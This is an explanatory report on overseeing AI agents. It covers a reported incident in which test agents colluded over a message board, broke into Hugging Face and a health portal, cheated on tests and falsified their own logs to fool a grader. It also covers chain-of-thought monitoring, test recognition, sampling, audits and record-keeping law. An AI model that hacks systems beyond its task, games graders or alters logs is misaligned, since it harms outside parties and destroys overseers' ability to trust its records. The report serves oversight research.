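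Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI, says the company found out that it was behind the attack when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that they had already been revoked.

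OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to document the Medicare break-in, and the company took at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. More than a third of the total delay therefore had nothing to do with reading logs, and better monitoring software would not have shortened that part. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded it was better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports.

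OpenAI sent its email about the break-in to a public inbox for security tips, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the break-in for nine days. The government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI accepted at the hearing that the agency might never have known about the break-in without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

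The table includes only incidents that somebody found. Any still undiscovered have longer delays, so an average of the known delays would be too low. OpenAI is now reviewing tests going back to November 2025. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

### What investigators rebuilt from the Hugging Face logs

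In August, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on about 1,300 agent transcripts that include the chain of thought, and on a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files.

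Matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly took part in it.

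The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already obtained the test's answers by cheating. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grading program worked, because they assumed in their reasoning that it would reject an answer found in the wrong way. The Decoder had earlier described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. A log of commands alone would hardly have revealed the agents' motive, since an agent looking for answers and one looking for grading rules might open the same files.

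Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. They gave start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. To find out how much activity was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also made the log show something other than what the computer did. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but subtle ones would have been harder to find. Some agents deleted log files in their own workspaces, which had little effect because OpenAI kept the main record elsewhere. The investigators saw no successful deletion from the main record, though they couldn't rule it out. People can rely on an agent's log only if they keep it where the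 agent can't change it.

### Monitoring the chain of thought

A provider can also have a second model read an agent's chain of thought and actions while the agent works, and raise an alert if it finds signs of misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI had such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That's plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Several noted that the attack was outside their task or unethical and carried on anyway, while a few refused to take part for the same reason. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so detecting it now isn't a fair test of how they will do on the next one. The monitors' usefulness also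 depends on their false-positive rate and on whether someone acts on the alert. No one acted after the sightings in May.

OpenAI has since required this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in training or testing. For models in the class of its newer GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, 30,000 agents acting once a minute would take 900,000 actions, though a pause would normally affect far fewer agents.

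This method depends on models continuing to write down what drives their actions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites work by OpenAI suggesting that chains of thought are getting harder to monitor as models become more capable. Mitchell and colleagues point to earlier evidence that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to an action.

The July transcripts show a milder version of the problem. Wijk and colleagues found snippets of the agents' reasoning hard to interpret without much context, because the agents wrote in shorthand full of private names. One agent refused to join the attack, writing "I_DECLINE_public_HF_RCE_as_offtask_prodethical". A security engineer could work out that this meant that running code on Hugging Face's live systems was off-task and unethical, but decoding thousands of such messages would take a long time.

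The agents that tampered with their transcripts made no apparent effort to disguise their chain of thought, and one wrote a question there about whether its thoughts were logged at all. This could change if developers penalise models in training for reasoning openly about cheating. The models may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor would then raise fewer alerts about the same behaviour.

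### When a model recognises a test, or fails to

Companies test agents to predict how they'll behave in real use, but the prediction fails if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the company will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in real use. People also check more carefully than usual when they suspect that some errors have been planted.

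Reasoning about a test can also create misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's explicit reasoning about how someone will train or grade it. Some of the July agents found a published description of their test and concluded that the grader would check how they had reached the answer. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. But because the agents assumed that a program would read their transcripts, they had a reason to falsify them. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the grading program, not people, but an altered log misleads human readers just as well.

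Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake in all three incidents, according to Mexico Business News. They assumed they were still inside a simulation when they had reached real systems. A transcript in which the model writes that it's only doing an exercise therefore doesn't prove that it was, and someone has to check whether the systems it reached were real.

Test results also depend on the set-up in which a model runs. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but a result that changes so much with the set-up is a poor guide to what would happen in an untested one. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI thinks tests are more useful when they match the environments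 and long working periods of real use.

### Work that the reviewer could not have done

A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the knowledge to judge an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too much on AI in areas just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer has an agent write in an unfamiliar language. The programmer can broadly follow the code but may not recognise a mistake that a specialist would see at once.

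In some fields, a computer can do the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small core program accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic. If a specialist needed a week to referee each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about 15 years. A computer can check a formal proof much faster, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

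People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd equals seven, because no such number exists to contradict it. A manuscript could present an equally empty result as a breakthrough. To find the flaw, a mathematician would have to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The manuscripts without a formal proof need ordinary refereeing, and OpenAI said they could contain errors.

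Few jobs have a result that a machine can check so completely. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so they missed the silent defects in the programming experiment. A machine also can't fully check whether a benefit decision is fair, because nobody has a formal definition of a fair one.

A correct result may also not show how the agent got it. This matters a great deal when an agent has to obtain statistics or pass a test, though hardly at all for a theorem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. The Medicare agent's figures might all have been accurate, and OpenAI's grader in July would have accepted an answer an agent got by cheating.

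### What a random sample can catch

If reading everything would take 15,000 people, reading one action in 1,000 would take 15. Whether that is enough depends on how common the problem is. If a share *p* of runs contain it, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs includes at least one is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. If the total was 50,000, those 1,200 were 2.4% of the agents, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If the company had drawn the sample while the tests were still running, a reader would probably have noticed the message board use, because the agents wrote so openly.

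Anthropic's incidents were far rarer. If each was confined to a single run, only three of the 141,000 runs contained one, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have had to read about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance. Sampling works well for finding frequent behavior, but reliably finding a single disastrous run requires searching every log, which only software can do.

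A provider can improve its chances of finding problems by sampling more heavily where they are more likely. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Reviewers who concentrated on unsolved tasks would have had a much better chance of finding the board. But they would have needed a reason to suspect those tasks beforehand, and would still have had to check a few random runs from the other tasks.

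### AI reviewers and their errors

Most large-scale review now starts with a language model. Blockchain News reports that in the five months to March 2026, an OpenAI monitor examined tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. It sent about 1,000 to people for review, many of them from deliberate tests. At ten minutes each, one person could review all 1,000 in about a month. As with a low override count, we can't tell from the number of runs sent for review whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed a lot.

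Reading old logs this way is expensive but possible. Information Age reports that at the October hearing, OpenAI described using AI models to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records at a cost of over $500,000 a day.

Wijk and colleagues describe what such reviewers get wrong. Their 1,300 transcripts, at a million tokens each, would have taken one person more than 30 years to read. So the investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the data, looked for patterns and pulled out passages for people to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to accept their conclusions.

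The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and probably others that they never caught. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers look better intentioned or more impressive than they were. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of this. They thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

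*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* measured how well a model can detect flattery, lying, cheating on programming tasks and other bad behaviour in transcripts. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the reviewer gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. A separate, more capable model that read the transcripts averaged 0.828, while a version of the original model trained to answer questions about its own behaviour averaged 0.907.

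Reviewers with these scores would still raise many false alarms. If the scores for good and bad transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.828 has to flag about 48% of the good transcripts to catch 90% of the bad ones, and a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.907 has to flag about 28%. A monitor may do much better on serious misbehaviour, because the researchers had left out the chain of thought to make the task harder, and an agent that breaks into a server leaves more obvious traces than one that flatters someone. But it would need to do much better, because even a 1% false-positive rate would produce 432,000 false alarms in the day's log of 43.2 million actions.

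When the models could reason before answering, the self-trained reviewer no longer had a clear lead and did about as well as a strong outside model.

In a more practical trial, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system in place. OpenAI reports that the new system caught considerably more than the old safeguards had, and judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model looked for a missing resource by connecting to other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. Others might consider that more serious. OpenAI also already knew about all of these cases, so the trial can't show how the system handles new kinds of misbehaviour.

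### Whether AI reviewers extend human oversight or replace it

People who see AI review as an extension of human oversight can point to OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents. According to IT Brief New Zealand, if the monitor pauses a session, the user can look at what happened and decide whether the agent should continue. A person still makes the decision, but without software reading the session, they wouldn't have known that anything was wrong.

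Critics reply that the person sees only what the software picked out. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person "can independently see into the loop". Someone who receives seven alerts a day from millions of runs can judge those seven, but doesn't know what the monitor let through. Over time, software may make the decisions too. Users already let an automated reviewer approve many of a coding agent's actions, and OpenAI eventually aims to have severe cases trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

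Automatic shutdown is still sensible when agents can do serious damage in the minutes a person takes to read an alert. Another company may lose its data if the decision comes too late, which is worse than interrupting a run because of a false alarm. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the shutdown is control, and oversight is the work of people who check afterwards whether it stopped the right runs and what it failed to stop.

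That work is possible only if people can find the monitor's mistakes without relying on the monitor. They can read a random sample of the runs it passed, plant misbehaviour and count how much it catches, and take reports from outsiders seriously, since Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did. AI review extends human oversight if a provider does these things, but if its staff only answer alerts, they supervise only the part of the agents' work that the software flags, and its criteria determine what counts as a problem.

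The first arrangement need not take much staff time. If reviewing 1,000 alerts takes one person one month of a five-month period, that person has four months left to review runs that the monitor passed. At an hour per run, with software to help find the important passages, they could review roughly 650. A sample of that size would have about a 96% chance of including a fault that affects one run in 200, but only about a 6% chance if the fault affects one in 10,000.

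## Which uses leave no record, and who may inspect the records that exist

Monitoring requires a record and someone who is allowed to read it. Many uses of AI leave no record with the provider, and when there is one, the provider usually decides who sees it. Outsiders gained several new ways to inspect AI companies in 2026, but these mostly cover the companies' tests and safety systems, and very few outsiders can read what users wrote.

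### Uses that nobody can fully see

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, leave the largest gap in the records. If someone runs one on a home computer, its developer sees nothing after the download. A company that runs one on its own servers can log everything, including the chain of thought, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to share. Download counts don't measure use, because a downloaded model may run all day or never be opened.

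The gap in records matters more as open-weight models improve. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Earlier that year, it estimated that a model small enough to run on one home graphics card could typically match the leading models from a year or less earlier. Both estimates are based on benchmarks, and the lag may have changed since. If it is still close to that short, a provider that blocks a dangerous use of its newest model delays determined users by months.

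Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers once the model has responded. OpenAI has usually kept API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can opt out. A hospital might opt out because patient notes can't leak from the provider's servers if they were never stored there. The provider can still run a classifier while the model answers, but nobody can check later what the classifier missed unless the hospital keeps its own log.

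When a company builds a product on another company's AI model, records of how people use the product are split between companies. The maker of a homework app knows each pupil's account and history. The model's developer receives the text of each request, often with no sign of who sent it, and can't reliably group the requests into sessions. If the app's maker instead rents the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the developer generally doesn't receive the text.

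People also spread their work over several providers. Suppose each provider investigates an account after 30 suspicious requests in a week. Someone who sends 25 to each of three providers has made 75 without triggering an investigation. Anthropic likewise could see only the part of the 2025 espionage campaign that went through Claude. Providers could pool their warnings, but to recognise the same person they would have to share account details with competitors.

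When staff use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, the employer has no record to review, though the provider may hold the conversations under a personal account. In a survey that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% of British employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft benefits from a high number because it sells approved tools, but employees have little reason to admit to something they didn't do. An employer that logs everything could end up knowing less than one that monitors lightly, if the logging leads staff to use AI on their phones instead.

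All these gaps limit what a provider can infer from the records it does have. Let *z* be the share of use that it can't see, and *r* the rate of misuse in the rest. Then:

$$(1-z)\,r \;\le\; \text{overall misuse rate} \;\le\; (1-z)\,r + z$$

If a provider can't see a fifth of all use and finds misuse in 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 20.08%. The upper figure is absurd, since it assumes every hidden conversation is misuse, but the provider can't rule it out from its logs. It has to narrow the range with other evidence, for example that its zero-retention customers are businesses it has approved. Approval is a fair reason to expect little misuse by hospitals, but it doesn't cover models run on home computers, which people who expect a ban have a reason to choose.

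### What European law requires companies to record

The EU's AI Act requires records for the high-risk systems that also need human oversight under Article 14:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.
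- Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

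The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, they will have little practical effect before those dates. An ordinary chatbot generally isn't high-risk, so these articles don't require its provider to keep conversations.

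A reporting deadline shortens only the time between finding an incident and reporting it. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare break-in, Australia would have heard at least two weeks earlier, but OpenAI would not have found the break-in any sooner.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a specified purpose, and in many circumstances it gives people the right to have their data erased. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

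Six months will sometimes be too short a time to keep logs. A patient who brings a negligence claim in the eighth month may find that the hospital has already deleted the log. OpenAI's review of its agents' past tests goes back to November 2025, and if the company had deleted those logs after six months, it would have lost the earliest ones before the review began. Logs of internal tests consist mostly of an agent's own commands and reasoning, so a company can keep them for years with little harm to anyone's privacy. Deciding how long to keep users' conversations is harder, because they may contain things people have told nobody else.

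### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A court can order an AI company to keep conversations that users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought related claims. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs "indefinitely", including deleted and temporary chats, as *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports. The Times had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round its paywall might delete their history afterwards, according to Futurism.

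OpenAI objected that the order to retain chats broke long-standing privacy norms. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, suggesting that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for a legal process. OpenAI later regained the right to delete chats, but users had learned that a court could make it keep chats they had deleted.

The parties then disputed how many conversations the news organisations could see. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and did not include business or API customers, so even an order this large left some of the gaps in place.

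OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over the relevant conversations. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang had found in an earlier order that the logs were relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

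The difference between a search and a full sample matters for any kind of monitoring. A search for the newspapers' names could miss an answer that reproduced an article without naming its source, and the plaintiffs, given only the search results, could not have checked for such misses. The full sample also lets them estimate how often copying happens. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in 100,000, the sample would contain about 200 examples.

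OpenAI objected mainly that nearly all of these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It removed or masked personal details before handing over the chats, and its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. These measures reduce the intrusion but don't eliminate it. Stein accepted Wang's view that, with such protections, the relevance of the logs outweighed the privacy interest.

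In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking the reproduction of protected books and articles. Only logs from before the filter can show what ChatGPT did without it, so a company that deletes its old logs also deletes the evidence of how its earlier systems behaved.

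### Who can check the companies' findings

Most of what is known about how people use AI comes from the companies that sell it. Outsiders who want to check those findings have several routes, but each gives them access to different material:

| Route | What outsiders can inspect | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public or donated conversations | Full text from people who agreed to share it | Volunteers and researchers |
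| Audits under Illinois law | Material needed to judge whether the company complies | The law, though the company hires the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Some models, training data, safety systems and staff | An agreement with the company |
| White House accord | The company's controls and detection systems | The company |
| European Commission requests | The company's answers and documents | The Commission, under the AI Act |

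Of these routes, only public datasets let any researcher read the conversations and publicly dispute what others conclude from them. WildChat, which researchers used to prepare for Anthropic's 2026 pilot, contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, collected them by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. If one researcher's classifier labels a conversation sycophantic, another researcher can read it and dispute the label, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with a conversation summarised by Clio.

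But people who know that strangers will read their chats may leave out whatever matters most to overseers. The models in WildChat are also old, and the dataset doesn't show whether a provider flagged a conversation or what its staff did next. Chat histories that users donate can be more recent and more complete, but they come from far fewer people.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the first audits are due only from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an independent auditor will check each year whether a developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the audit requirement applies to developers with revenue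 above $500 million in the preceding year.

The developer will have to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. A developer with a weak safety framework can still do well in a compliance audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows that framework.

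### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only the finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development, as the Hugging Face attack did. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was seeking this kind of work, but the attack supports its argument because OpenAI had not monitored the tests involved.

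Earlier reviews suggest that giving outsiders access is useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on work with four large developers, concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission. The Hugging Face attack followed within months. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities.

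According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

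METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, listed customer data only as a reason for redactions. If customer data is off limits, METR can examine how Anthropic supervises its own agents, but it can't read the conversations behind Anthropic's estimate that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of requests for personal guidance.

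Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a client for other contracts has more to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding.

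On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. For example, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for weaknesses in its alignment tests. The first assessments cover models in training and internal use, so they won't check OpenAI's figures about the public.

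Apollo's access is more restricted than an employee's. It has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which staff Apollo's team may speak to. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is a plaintiff in the copyright dispute.) Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

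An employee who isn't on the approved list can still approach the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone with a complaint about the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Her objection is serious because people at OpenAI saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack that nobody connected, and internal messages are an obvious place to look for such signs.

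OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet the promise of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right, because Goodfire's debugging service may well make the models safer but doesn't provide an independent check.

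### What governments can ask for

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits six companies to internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December and aim to hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The four layers that Baker Botts lists don't include telling the public what an auditor finds, even if a monitor misses half of what it should catch.

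The European Commission can require providers of general-purpose AI models to supply information. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set concerned security, independent evaluation and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and it can evaluate a model itself if it doesn't learn enough. Inadequate safeguards can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe*.

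Even so, a written answer can contain only what the company knows. In early November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Brussels had received incident reports but lacked a complete overview, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that she had learned of some cases from the press. The request may still be useful because it gives a company a reason to search its old logs, as Anthropic did after hearing about OpenAI's case.

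American authorities are relying on older powers. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to compel testimony and documents in its investigation of AI companies. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's logs will probably be important evidence for or against that number. Lawsuits can reach records that a voluntary programme leaves out, but usually long after the harm.

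### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Privacy is the strongest objection to letting outsiders read conversations. Users didn't write their messages for an auditor, and many would be upset to learn that one had read them. But the provider's own reviewers already read some flagged conversations, and an auditor who read the same ones on the provider's premises, under the same rules, would intrude only slightly more.

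An auditor could check a published rate with far fewer than 20 million chats. If a company's classifier labels conversations as sycophantic, an auditor could read 400 random conversations with that label and estimate the share labeled correctly to within about 5 percentage points. Estimating how many sycophantic conversations the classifier missed would require reading many more. The company could ask users for consent first, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

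Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety information, because details of how a company trains a model may be valuable to competitors and also explain why the model cheats. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for giving evaluators deep access. The company can't publish everything, so it lets evaluators see confidential material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Redactions can still remove evidence readers need to judge those conclusions. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly address this problem. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its findings, and OpenAI may not redact something just because it is unfavourable.

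Security is a legitimate reason for some limits. Every extra person with access gives a thief another account to steal, and a report that describes a hole in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it. Companies can reduce these risks by making evaluators work on company hardware and by delaying publication of a weakness until it is fixed. OpenAI's terms provide for such a delay. Any such delay needs a deadline, though, because a company could otherwise postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.
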